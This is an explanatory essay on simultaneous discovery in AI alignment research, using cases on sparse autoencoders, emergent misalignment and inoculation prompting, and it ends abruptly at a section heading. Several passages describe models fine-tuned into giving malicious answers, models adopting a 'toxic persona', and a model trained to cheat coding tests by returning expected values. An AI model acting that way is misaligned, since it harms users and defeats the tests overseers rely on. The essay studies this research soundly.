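# What simultaneous discovery shows about the counterfactual value of an alignment finding

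## The argument and the terms it uses

Simultaneous discovery occurs when two or more groups independently reach substantially the same result within a short time. Historians of science also call this a multiple, and they call a discovery with only one known discoverer a singleton. Multiples also occur in AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and detecting when they do not. They raise the question of how much the first group added by publishing a finding that a second group was about to publish anyway.

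In an invented case, a researcher on a one-year grant spends five months developing a method for telling, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model is concealing something it knows. On 3 March she posts the method on a public forum, with code and results for two small models. On 24 March a large AI company publishes a paper on much the same method. Its staff had started the work the previous autumn and tested the method on a far bigger model, and they had not read her post. In April she applies to renew her grant, and the funder asks what the first one achieved. One possible answer is that it made the method public three weeks earlier.

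### Who does the research, and how a result gets its date

Those who might be called her competitors work in several kinds of places. The large laboratories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ alignment teams with access to models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. University groups do related work, often on models that anyone can download. Fellowships such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced mentors for some months, and Anthropic has advertised its own fellowship on its *Alignment Science Blog* since December 2024. Independent researchers hold no laboratory or university post and usually rely on grants or a fellowship. These categories can overlap. If a fellow writes a paper with a mentor from a laboratory, it is unclear whether to count one group or two.

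The field is small but growing fast. In 2025, around 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, a slightly wider category than alignment, at organisations devoted to it. That estimate excludes academics who do the same work under another name. Safety papers made up about 0.3% of what the three main machine-learning conferences accepted in 2019, and about 8% of what two of them had accepted by summer 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Someone who takes up a problem today therefore probably shares it with more people than she would have five years ago, including people she has never heard of.

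AI systems have recently started working as researchers too. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum for findings and some storage, and asked them to improve a score that measures how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic reports that its agents did better than human researchers in an April 2026 project on the same problem. Nine copies of one model that read one another's notes are hardly nine independent groups, but they make it easier to try many ideas at once and so may shorten how long such problems stay open.

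Many machine-learning papers first become public on arXiv, a free online repository that takes papers before peer review. Each arXiv paper has a submission date and an announcement date. According to the help page *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv records the submission date when the submitter clicks the final button. Readers see the paper only at the next announcement, and *Availability of submissions* lists five announcements a week, on the evenings of Sunday to Thursday. An author who submits just before 14:00 Eastern time on a Tuesday normally has a public paper six hours later. One who submits just after 14:00 on a Thursday waits until Sunday at 20:00, and moderation can add to that. A rival who finishes later but publishes a blog post that Saturday goes public first. The paper's number reflects the month of its first announcement, which arXiv will not back-date, so a paper submitted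 on the last day of March may carry an April number.

arXiv keeps every public version of a paper for good, partly, as *Submission Version Availability* explains, to help people verify "intellectual priority". Authors may replace a paper, though, and a replacement can contain results that the original lacked. An early date on a paper is thus no proof of an early date for everything in it. The careful way to date a result is to open the old versions and find the earliest one that contains it.

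Much alignment work never becomes a paper, or becomes one late. Independent researchers in particular often post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, discussion sites where posts appear immediately with a time stamp and can be edited later by their authors. arXiv, by contrast, may ask first-time submitters to find an established author to endorse them. Laboratories have also opened informal outlets. Anthropic's alignment team, for example, uses its blog for research notes and early findings that it thinks don't warrant a full publication. The blog's index sorts posts only by month, so a post listed under March and one listed under April may have appeared anywhere from a day to nearly two months apart.

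OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on the company's alignment blog, compares the blog to a "lab notebook" and promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". In *Announcing*, a LessWrong post introducing the blog, a member of OpenAI's alignment team recalled finding more safety research inside the company than expected, often too short or informal for the main company blog. A finding's publication date therefore shows when a group chose to release it, but the group may have had it for some time.

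ICML, one of the three main machine-learning conferences, does not require authors to discuss work that became public less than two months before the submission deadline. Its *Peer-review Ethics* counts such work as independent, concurrent research unless the two works share an author. If the deadline fell in April, the company in the invented case could submit its paper without mentioning the forum post of 3 March. The rule is a convenience for authors and reviewers that determines what an author must cite. It would apply even if the company's staff had read the post on the day it went up.

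### Gap, delay and counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a group's work is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened had the group not done the work:

> counterfactual value of group A = value(world with A's work) − value(world without A's work)

We can at least try to assess the world with the work in it, but we have to imagine the world without it. Most of the disagreement about multiples arises because people imagine that world differently.

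This report distinguishes between the gap and the delay. The gap is the time between the first and second public reports of a result. It can be measured from the record, subject to the problems with dates just described. The delay, which no record contains, is how much later the result would have become available if a given group, or several groups, had not done the work.

In the invented case, the gap is 21 days. If the researcher had spent her grant on something else and the company had carried on exactly as it did, the method would have become public on 24 March instead of 3 March, so the delay is also 21 days. Without the company, the delay is zero, because her post was already up. (The company may still have added something, such as the test on a bigger model, if that counts as part of the result.) Without either, the delay might be a month or ten years, since the record does not show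 when a third group would have found the method. The gap is therefore a fair guide to what would have happened without the first group, but a much poorer guide to what would have happened without both.

### Wentworth's parade

The alignment researcher John Wentworth presented the discouraging view in *Leading The Parade*, a LessWrong post from January 2024. He describes a person who marches at the head of a band, waving a baton. If that person wandered off down a side street, Wentworth supposes, the band would be confused for a moment and then carry on along the planned route. A scientist can likewise be a few steps ahead of people who are going the same way regardless. Wentworth first asks whether, if his own research succeeds and people adopt it, others would have done the same thing slightly later. He then turns to the history of science to find out how often the answer has been yes.

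Wentworth's example of a yes is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed in the later seventeenth century. He argues that because Leibniz also had it, calculus would have arrived at around the same time without Newton.

Wentworth's example of a discovery that nobody else was about to make is information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Engineers before Shannon tended to think that speech, telegraph code and pictures were different kinds of signal and needed different equipment. Shannon showed that the information in any message can be measured in a single unit, and that every channel has a capacity in that unit, a maximum rate at which it can reliably carry information from any kind of message. Wentworth gives several reasons for thinking that nobody else was close. He knows of no simultaneous discovery. The main earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph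 Hartley, was about twenty years old, and nobody had made significant progress from it towards Shannon's central ideas. No new tool, body of data or practical demand had appeared in the meantime to prompt the work. Shannon also went far beyond his predecessors, since his theorems posed a new question as well as answering it. Wentworth concludes that without Shannon the core ideas would probably have taken decades longer.

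The twenty years of inactivity are harder to dismiss than the point about demand. That point is debatable because Shannon had spent the war working on cryptography and communications at Bell Labs, and no similar programme existed in the 1920s.

Wentworth uses cases like these to identify two kinds of evidence that a discovery would have come soon without its discoverer. One is that somebody else made it at the same time or earlier, including earlier discoveries that people ignored because they had no use for them. The other is that the discovery came very shortly after something it depended on became available, such as a new instrument or data set. If someone sees a moon in the first week of using a new telescope, the next person with such a telescope would presumably have seen it too. This second kind of evidence doesn't require another discoverer, so even a singleton may have depended little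 on the person who made it. A long wait between the prerequisites and the discovery, as in Shannon's case, is evidence that the discovery would not have come soon without its discoverer.

Wentworth thinks that most celebrated scientific discoveries come with strong evidence of one or both kinds. He takes this mainly as a warning about fame. Newton and Leibniz are among the most famous mathematicians partly for something the world would have had without either of them, so a reader who imitates famous scientists may be imitating people who merely made their discoveries first. If someone recommends a management technique because Bell Labs used it, Wentworth wants to know whether the technique had anything to do with Shannon's work there.

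Wentworth also concedes that whether a discovery depended on its discoverer is a matter of degree, which softens the contrast between his two examples. He says the proper question is "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?" He would like someone to take a long list of discoveries and inventions, look for the two kinds of evidence in each case, estimate the delay to the nearest order of magnitude (months, years or decades) and sort the results. As far as he knew, nobody had done this. He suggests that bringing a discovery forward by ten years might be near the best that anyone has managed, but says he does not know. A short trial with the language model GPT-4 did not settle the matter. It classed nearly every discovery as already on its way, usually with the same generic argument about multiples, and Wentworth found it useful mainly as a source of rival discoverers to check.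 His claim about "most" discoveries therefore rests on his own reading, not on a count.

Three months later he went looking for the other end of the scale. In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?*, posted in April 2024 under his username johnswentworth, he observes that long lists of multiples exist and that they suit anyone who wants to know which parts of scientific progress were bound to happen. A researcher who wants to make a difference should study the opposite, discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making, and for those he could find no list. He offers four candidates to start one:

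- Shannon's information theory, for the reasons already given.
- Special relativity, where by his recollection Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics twenty years before Albert Einstein worked out what it meant.
- Penicillin, where (on the word of a chatbot) people had noticed the effect of mould on bacteria thirty years earlier and nobody had pursued it as a medicine.
- Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease, which came some two centuries after the microscope.

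Wentworth calls the list tentative, and at least one entry is doubtful. Lorentz published the equations of relativity in nearly their final form in 1904, and Poincaré presented his own version in June 1905, the month Einstein submitted his paper. Wentworth's point is about the interpretation, which he credits to Einstein alone, after others had the mathematics for two decades and missed its meaning. But these dates reduce that gap to a few years at most, so relativity may be more like calculus than like information theory.

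Wentworth's "singular" discoveries are also a narrower class than singletons. A singleton has one known discoverer, but a singular discovery must also be one that nobody else was close to making. That is much harder to check because it is a claim about people who published nothing.

### The argument in four premises

Wentworth writes about science as a whole, on a timescale of decades. In alignment research, rival reports can be weeks or months apart. The argument applies to a case like that of the researcher and the company as follows.

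1. The groups found the same thing.
2. They found it independently.
3. Without any one of them, the result would still have come within months.
4. A result is worth little more for coming months earlier.

So each group added little.

The premises depend on one another. The usual evidence that the delay would have been short is that the two groups found the same thing independently. If the company was going to publish on 24 March whatever the researcher did, then without her the world would have waited three weeks. But if the two methods differ in some way that matters, the company's paper would not have supplied what hers did. And if the company got the idea from her, then without her there might have been no paper on 24 March at all. The delay could also have been short for other reasons, for instance because a newly released model had just made the experiment easy, and then it would not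 matter much whether a second group existed.

A short delay makes a contribution small only if little of value depended on having the result during those months. *Leading The Parade* gives hardly any argument that this condition holds. Wentworth treats a discovery that would have come soon anyway as one that made little difference, which is natural enough for calculus, since a few months' delay in the seventeenth century would have no visible effect today. The restated argument needs an explicit premise that a short delay matters little.

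Three of the questions are factual: whether the groups found the same thing, whether they did so independently, and how soon the result would otherwise have come. To answer the first, one can compare the two papers. For the second, one can ask people what they had read and whom they had talked to, and sometimes check their answers against drafts and code. The third is harder because it concerns events that did not happen, so all the evidence is indirect. How much a few months are worth is a question of value, but answering it also requires knowing who would have used the result in that time and for what.

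### The claim that others were close as well

*Leading The Parade* also makes a stronger claim that is not among the four premises. Wentworth holds that calculus would very likely have appeared shortly afterwards even if Newton and Leibniz had both done other things. He reasons that if two people discovered it at around the same time, "it would be rather surprising if nobody else was on the ...". Two discoveries close together suggest that the problem had become ready to be solved, which should have attracted other people to it as well.

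The weaker claim, that the result would have come soon even if either one of the two had been absent, relies on a known rival whose work anyone can read. The stronger claim relies on rivals whom nobody has identified. Some readers of the post replied that only a handful of people alive at the time could have invented calculus, in which case the success of two of them is little evidence that a third would have succeeded.

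An example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose the detection method is worth 100 units if it becomes public on 3 March and 98 if it becomes public on 24 March. Without the researcher, the world would have 98, so her counterfactual value is 2. Without the company, it would still have 100, so the company's counterfactual value is 0, leaving aside the bigger model. If a third group would have published in June, when the method would have been worth 90, the researcher and the company together added 10. If nobody else would have thought of it for four years, when it would have been worth 15, they together added 85. It is then a puzzle how to divide the 85 between them, since the counterfactual value of each alone is almost nothing. In both cases, all four premises hold, the researcher's own figure is 2, and the two reports are three weeks apart.

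## Whether the groups found the same thing, and found it independently

Papers contain a fair amount of evidence on the first two premises, that the groups found the same thing and that they found it independently. Authors describe their methods, many note overlapping "concurrent work", and in the acknowledgements they thank people who read drafts or gave advice. In the three alignment cases below, that evidence supports a weaker version of each premise than the argument needs.

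Two papers can match on one level and differ on another:

- The question: both groups ask the same thing and would give the same one-sentence answer.
- The method: they reach the answer by the same procedure.
- The evidence: they use the same models, data and measurements.
- The framing: they give the result the same name and explanation, and draw the same lesson from it.

Whether two groups found "the same thing" depends partly on who is going to use the finding. In the invented case, the researcher and the company asked the same question and used much the same method, but the company's evidence came from a far bigger model. A reader who only wanted to know whether concealment leaves a trace inside a model could have learned that from either, but an engineer deciding whether to use the method on a large commercial model needed the company's paper.

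One test of independence is whether either group would have reached the result at the same time without the other. If both built on an earlier paper or a new tool, each needed that prerequisite but not the other group. Part of the value then belongs to whoever supplied the prerequisite, and other people who had access to it may have been close too. Informal contact, such as describing the idea over lunch, weakens the case for independence more, because the second group might not have found the result without the first. Coordinated release affects only the date. If two groups learn that they overlap and agree to publish together, or one hurries to catch up, each would have got the result anyway, but the gap between their publication dates no longer shows how long the finding would have been delayed if one group had been absent.

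### Sparse autoencoders, 2022 and 2023

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. Researchers want to interpret these activations, but a single neuron (one position in the list) often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features of the text than it has neurons, each as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons.

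A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. It rebuilds each list of activations from a set of learned directions, and its training minimises

> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one and c records how much of each direction went into it. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second, weighted by α, penalises the use of many directions at once. If this works, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as an apostrophe.

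Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the technique in December 2022. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to two small, publicly available models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had a language model describe what each direction responded to, then predict its activity on new text from the description alone. The directions did better on this test than single neurons or the output of older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. In October 2023, a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same kind of autoencoder on a one-layer language model.

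The two 2023 papers address the same question with essentially the same method, but their evidence differs. Cunningham and colleagues worked on models with many layers, compared their directions with several alternatives, and showed that editing a few of them could change which name a model used to finish a sentence. Anthropic's team examined a much simpler model in more detail, and the company could afford to study bigger ones later. By May 2024, its researchers had used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

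The three discoveries were not independent, and they look more like one line of research with two branches. Sharkey is an author of both the December report and the September paper, and Cunningham and colleagues write that they built on the earlier work. The idea of superposition owes much to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from a mostly Anthropic team. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces the autoencoders to image-recognition papers of 2011 and 2014. Anthropic's study came out only a few weeks after the September paper, so the team had probably started work before that paper appeared. But it could have read the December report, which was ten months old by then.

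Later papers tend to cite the two 2023 papers side by side, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does. The method has become a standard tool with known weaknesses. In March 2026, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* still presented it as a scalable way to break activations into readable parts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the directions whose activity changes most when a model starts to misbehave may not cause the misbehaviour, and they propose a different way of choosing which directions to examine.

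### Directions behind emergent misalignment, June 2025

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

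Four months later, two groups reported directions inside models that control the effect. One group published two papers, whose first authors were Edward Turner and Anna Soligo and whose other authors were mostly the same. Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest models that show emergent misalignment. They produced a 14-billion-parameter model, small by commercial standards, that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Soligo and colleagues averaged such a model's activations separately over its misaligned and aligned answers, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing it from misaligned models, including ones misaligned by other training data, made them behave better.

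Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million directions. They compared each direction's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each of these to the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and subtracted the promising ones from misaligned models to see whether that stopped it. Ten directions passed both tests. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

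Both groups would summarize their findings by saying that a direction in the activations controls emergent misalignment and that one can turn it up or down. Their methods overlap only in part. Soligo's method needs no autoencoder and yields a direction without a description. The OpenAI team's method takes a lot of compute but produces a list of directions with readable labels, several of them related to sarcasm. The evidence hardly overlaps, because outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o's activations and the OpenAI team did not use the small open models.

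Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters early in training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens an unpleasant one because that character would give such advice. This framing suggested places to look that the direction alone would not have. The team read the written reasoning of models it had rewarded for wrong answers, and found some of them adopting a "bad boy persona". It also found that the toxic-persona direction became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's measured misalignment was still zero, so a developer could use that increase as an early warning.

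Neither group could have done this work without Betley's paper, and both say so. There is less evidence that the groups were in contact with each other. Wang and colleagues thank Owain Evans, an author of the Betley paper, and several Anthropic researchers including Bricken, but not Turner, Soligo or any of their co-authors. They cite Soligo's paper in support of their own hypothesis, so they had read it before they finished writing, though this doesn't show that they took the idea from it. They list the Turner and Soligo papers as concurrent work that corroborates their findings.

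Researchers have since used different parts of each group's work. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the OpenAI team's approach to four open models. They again found directions for sarcasm and for the personas that people use to trick models into breaking rules, and they could make aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time by adding single directions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a light fine-tuning set-up and a 2025 collection of bad-advice data that appear to be Turner's. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that were fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice and misbehave in roughly 27% to 35% of their answers. The June papers were not substitutes for someone planning an experiment, who would have had no labelled features to look for without the OpenAI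 paper and fewer cheap models to look in without Turner's. A reviewer of the field can still treat them as one finding, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) places them in a single "convergent literature".

### Inoculation prompting, October 2025

Two papers from October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both address the problem that training data often teaches a model a bad habit along with a useful skill. Both add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad habit. When the model is later used without that instruction, it mostly doesn't show the habit.

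Tan and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. A model trained on them picks up both traits. If the training examples begin with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answers in English but still often uses capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

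The papers agree on the question and the basic method, but the details differ.

| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the instruction | System prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) | The user's message |
| Main models | GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B |
| Unwanted behaviour | Emergent misalignment, hidden triggers, traits passed on through seemingly unrelated data | Cheating on coding tests, reliance on misleading correlations, flattery, toxic replies |
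| Particular strength | Experiments on why the technique works | Tests of whether useful skills survive, and a rule for choosing the instruction |

Some of these differences would change what a developer does. Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on cheating answers to coding problems, which returned whatever value the visible test expected. With the best instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, because it still learned how to write code. They also found that instructions which strongly provoke the bad habit before training tend to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This did not hold for one model that did not follow instructions to begin with. Their preliminary experiments also suggested, as Tan's paper did not, that putting the instruction in the user's message preserves skills better than putting it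 in the system prompt.

Wichers and colleagues say that Tan and colleagues' paper does not measure how well models learn new capabilities, which is mostly fair. Tan and colleagues did check that their models still learned the narrow task and did not get noticeably worse at following instructions, but in the emergent-misalignment experiments that task was itself something like writing insecure code.

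In their acknowledgements, Wichers and colleagues write that they "discovered we were testing the same idea" and that Daniel Tan then suggested the name. Tan's group thanks Samuel Marks, one of Wichers's co-authors, for feedback. Both groups evidently had the idea before they compared notes, which they did before publication. The papers alone don't show how much either group changed its experiments as a result. The groups certainly did not arrive independently at the title, which is what makes the two papers look most alike.

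They had a common starting point as well. Betley's finding that insecure code does no harm when presented as educational is already a form of inoculation, and both papers treat it as one. Tan was among Betley's co-authors. Both October papers also cite a third concurrent work, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, which applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning (training by reward). Azarbal and Wichers are co-authors on each other's papers, so the three concurrent papers came from at most two separate groups. The October papers cite each other, so each team knew of the other's paper before finishing its own. Neither paper mentions an agreement on timing, but the short gap between them is weak evidence of how far apart they would have been if the teams hadn't known of each other's work.

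Later criticism applies more directly to Tan's paper than to Wichers's. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated Tan's insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1, with the training instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and found that misaligned answers could return under harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues had already reported that telling the model "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back. Someone would have to test Wichers's version to find out whether this also happens to a model inoculated against cheating on tests.

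### What a second paper adds when the result is the same

Sometimes the differences are small. In *Two Research Teams Submitted the Same Paper to Nature*, Robertson (2023) describes hearing from the editors of *Nature Human Behaviour* that another group had submitted a similar paper on the same dataset. The teams had submitted within three days of each other, and they found almost identical results using different methods. Robertson notes that researchers dread this because it can make months or years of work seem wasted.

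A second paper of this kind is at least a check on the first, and how good a check depends on what the two share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a new result a 60% chance of being right. A second group would confirm a correct result 90% of the time and a mistaken one 20% of the time. If the second group confirms it, the reader's confidence should rise to about 87%:

> 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

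If both groups relied on the same flawed data, the second group might confirm a mistaken result 80% of the time, and confidence would rise only to about 63%. Robertson's case lies between these. The agreement makes it unlikely that the finding came from one team's choice of analysis, but any flaw in the dataset would have affected both teams.

This complicates the argument that each group added little. The better the evidence that two groups worked independently, the more their agreement is worth. Both groups contribute that value, because if either had done something else, there would have been one unconfirmed result instead of two that agree. In the earlier example, the company's counterfactual value was zero apart from its test on a bigger model, but it is more than zero if the company's paper also raises readers' confidence in the researcher's method.

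An important result might have been replicated anyway, but a planned replication usually starts from the published answer, and people who get a different one may suspect their own code first. Two groups that don't know about each other avoid this problem. A team that learns of its rival halfway through, as both inoculation teams did, loses some of that advantage.

Vetter's tests on four open models show that the persona account is not peculiar to GPT-4o, which a second run on GPT-4o could not have shown. A second paper can also reach people who missed or ignored the first. In the invented case, a company engineer who never reads the forum would learn of the method only from the company's own paper, and an independent researcher might find the version for small models, with code attached, far more useful. This wider reach is harder to measure, because citations do not show which of two papers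 led someone to use a method.

### Two proofs from the same AI model

In a quantum cryptography case from July 2026, the groups' findings were nearly the same on every level. Unclonable encryption hides a message in a quantum state so that a thief cannot split the state between two accomplices and have both read the message once they learn the key. If the message is a single bit, a 0 or a 1, the accomplices can both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess. A good scheme keeps their chance of both being right very close to one half. Earlier schemes did not achieve this, took too long to run, or needed extra assumptions.

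The new scheme picks its key at random from the Pauli operators, a standard family of measurements on n quantum bits, and encodes the message in the result that the chosen measurement will give. The probability that both accomplices recover it is at most

> 1/2 + 1/2 · √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

which is about 50.05% for 20 quantum bits.

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the problem in the same talk in Berkeley. Later that month, Ragavan gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released, and so did Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper to arXiv on a Thursday at 10:35 Pacific time, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later. The two groups learned of the overlap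 that day from a student of Ananth's who is a friend of Ragavan's.

Ananth and Sahai submitted to arXiv 25 minutes before its Thursday deadline, and Ragavan submitted about three hours after them, missing it. On arXiv's normal timetable, that difference would appear in the public record as a gap of three days.

Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls his construction and proof "essentially identical" to Ananth and Sahai's. The only real difference he reports is in an intermediate step, where his proof relies on which pairs of Pauli operators give the same product in either order, and theirs relies on the fact that any two different Pauli operators are orthogonal (the matrix equivalent of being at right angles). The three then merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which includes both proofs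 of the step.

Even this small difference proved useful. Before the end of July, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026), in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, extended the result from one bit to messages of any length. They say they did so without AI tools. They used a lemma from Ananth and Sahai's proof and removed a computational assumption that Ragavan's paper had needed for longer messages.

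A third group complicates the count. The merged paper describes Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026), in *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, as concurrent and independent. But *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (August 2026) says the same work generalises Ananth and Sahai's proof. Both descriptions may be right about different parts of the work, so a paper described as independent may not be independent in every part.

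Ananth and colleagues also call their original conversations with the model "concurrent and independent", and in the ordinary sense they were. Neither group had seen the other's work, and they used the model differently. Ragavan let it run for two hours at a time, then checked the results and redirected it. He steered it towards a simpler type of argument than it had been trying, and it found a full proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a UCLA system in which AI models propose solutions and criticise them.

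But the groups shared the talk, the literature and the model. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published a very similar one, which used a smaller set of keys and lacked a proof of the stronger security. If the model had information from that paper, both groups had a prerequisite that neither noticed at first.

None of this is a problem for the question of who was replaceable. Either paper would have appeared that day without the other, Ananth and Sahai's in the morning and Ragavan's in the afternoon. Their use of the same model also strengthens the case that others would have followed. Ananth told Scientific American that he had been preparing himself for the overlap, since "everybody has access to it".

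Two conversations with one model check a result less well than two groups of people thinking separately, because the model may make the same mistake twice. This matters little for a proof. The authors checked the argument themselves and released a version of its main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer program verifies every step. Most alignment results are experimental and cannot be verified that way. If two groups let the same model design their experiments and interpret the data, their agreement could be closer to the 63% case than to the 87% one.

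Ragavan had tried this problem without success a couple of years earlier. Since both groups used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, two proofs on one day suggest that the problem had become easy for people with that model. We can infer very little from the timing about how long the problem would have stayed open without it.

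## How long the finding would have been delayed

The third premise is that if any one of the groups had not worked on the problem, the result would still have come within months. When two groups worked independently and published a few weeks apart, this is usually true and fairly easy to check. It is much harder to check the stronger claim that the result would have come within months if neither group had worked on it.

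### The delay depends on who is missing

Suppose several groups worked on the same question without hearing about one another. If some of them had done something else, the result would have come out when the first of the remaining groups published it.

| Group removed | Result first public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | t₂ | t₂ − t₁, the gap |
| The second only | t₁ | None |
| Both | t₃ | t₃ − t₁, unknown |

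The record normally contains the first two dates but rarely t₃. There may never have been a third group, and a third group that reads one of the papers will usually stop or change its project.

Structural biology is a good field for testing whether the gap between two teams' publications equals the delay there would have been without the first team. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and nearly all journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before a paper appears. The archive keeps the entry confidential until publication, typically for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases where one team had already uploaded its structure when another team's structure of the same or a very similar protein came out. The team that was scooped had finished its structure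 without seeing the other team's result. Hill and Stein infer that it would have published the first paper on the protein if the other team had not.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. The Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013 and the Leiden team on 3 April. The archive released Irvine's structure on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about nine weeks later. The teams finished a week apart, and the publication process added the other eight weeks.

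The gap between the two teams is a worse guide to the delay when the second team learns of the first team's result before finishing. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. Those teams more often used molecular replacement, which uses a similar known structure as a template, so the winner had probably made their work easier. If so, they would have taken longer without the winner, and the delay would have been longer than the gap. But they also put more structures into their papers and wrote more about what the protein does, and they took 1.4 years longer between collecting data and uploading than teams that lost after uploading. Some of that extra time was presumably a response to losing (slow teams are also more likely to lose before uploading), and to that extent the gap is longer than the delay.

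The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders. If Anthropic's team drew on the December 2022 report, its paper might have come out even later without that report, or not at all.

### A model of the wait for the next group

The delay without both groups depends on a date that nobody recorded, so estimating it requires a model. The simplest one gives each finding a constant discovery rate λ, the chance per month that some other group reaches it. Divide a period of t months into n short steps. The chance that nobody arrives in any one step is 1 − λt/n, and the chance that nobody arrives in the whole period is

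> (1 − λt/n)ⁿ → e^(−λt) as n grows

The average wait is 1/λ. If the rate is one-sixth per month, the average wait is six months.

For a particular finding, though, nobody knows λ. A convenient way to describe the uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which gives each possible λ a weight proportional to

> λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

Here a (the shape) controls how closely the plausible values of λ bunch together, and b (confusingly also called a rate) sets the timescale. In an invented example with a = 2 and b = 12 months, the average λ is a/b, or one-sixth per month. A fixed rate of one-sixth would give an expected wait of six months, but the expected wait here is b/(a − 1), or 12 months, because problems that hardly anyone is working on have rates near zero, and their very long waits pull the average up. Half the time, somebody makes the finding within five months.

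Now suppose that k rivals turn up in t months. The probability of that under a given λ is proportional to λᵏ · e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the original weights gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b. The new estimate is therefore

> expected further wait = (b + t) / (a + k − 1)

| Rivals in the month after the first report | Expected further wait | Chance that nobody else arrives for another year |
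|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 27% |
| One | 6.5 months | 14% |
| Three | 3.25 months | 4% |

If the only rival reports a month after the first group, the expected delay without either group is 7.5 months from the first report, more than seven times the gap between the two reports. This delay includes the one-month gap and the further wait after it.

The length of the gap between papers hardly affects the estimated delay. A rival who appears after one day brings the expected further wait down to 6.0 months, and one who appears after a month brings it down to 6.5, because the two are about equally good evidence that someone else was on the way to the finding. The number of independent rivals matters far more. The three concurrent papers on inoculation came from at most two separate groups, so they count as one rival, not two.

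The starting assumptions matter even more. If b is 120 months instead of 12, the expected wait before any rival appears is ten years, and one rival after a month only reduces it to about five. That rival roughly halves the estimate for either value of b, so someone who thought the problem obscure to begin with should still expect a long wait.

Once a result is public, the people who could have found it independently tend to hear about it and work on something else. So if no one else reports finding it in the years after the first report, that isn't evidence that the rate of independent discovery was low. The useful evidence about that rate comes from the period before those people hear about the result.

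### The five people who could have found calculus

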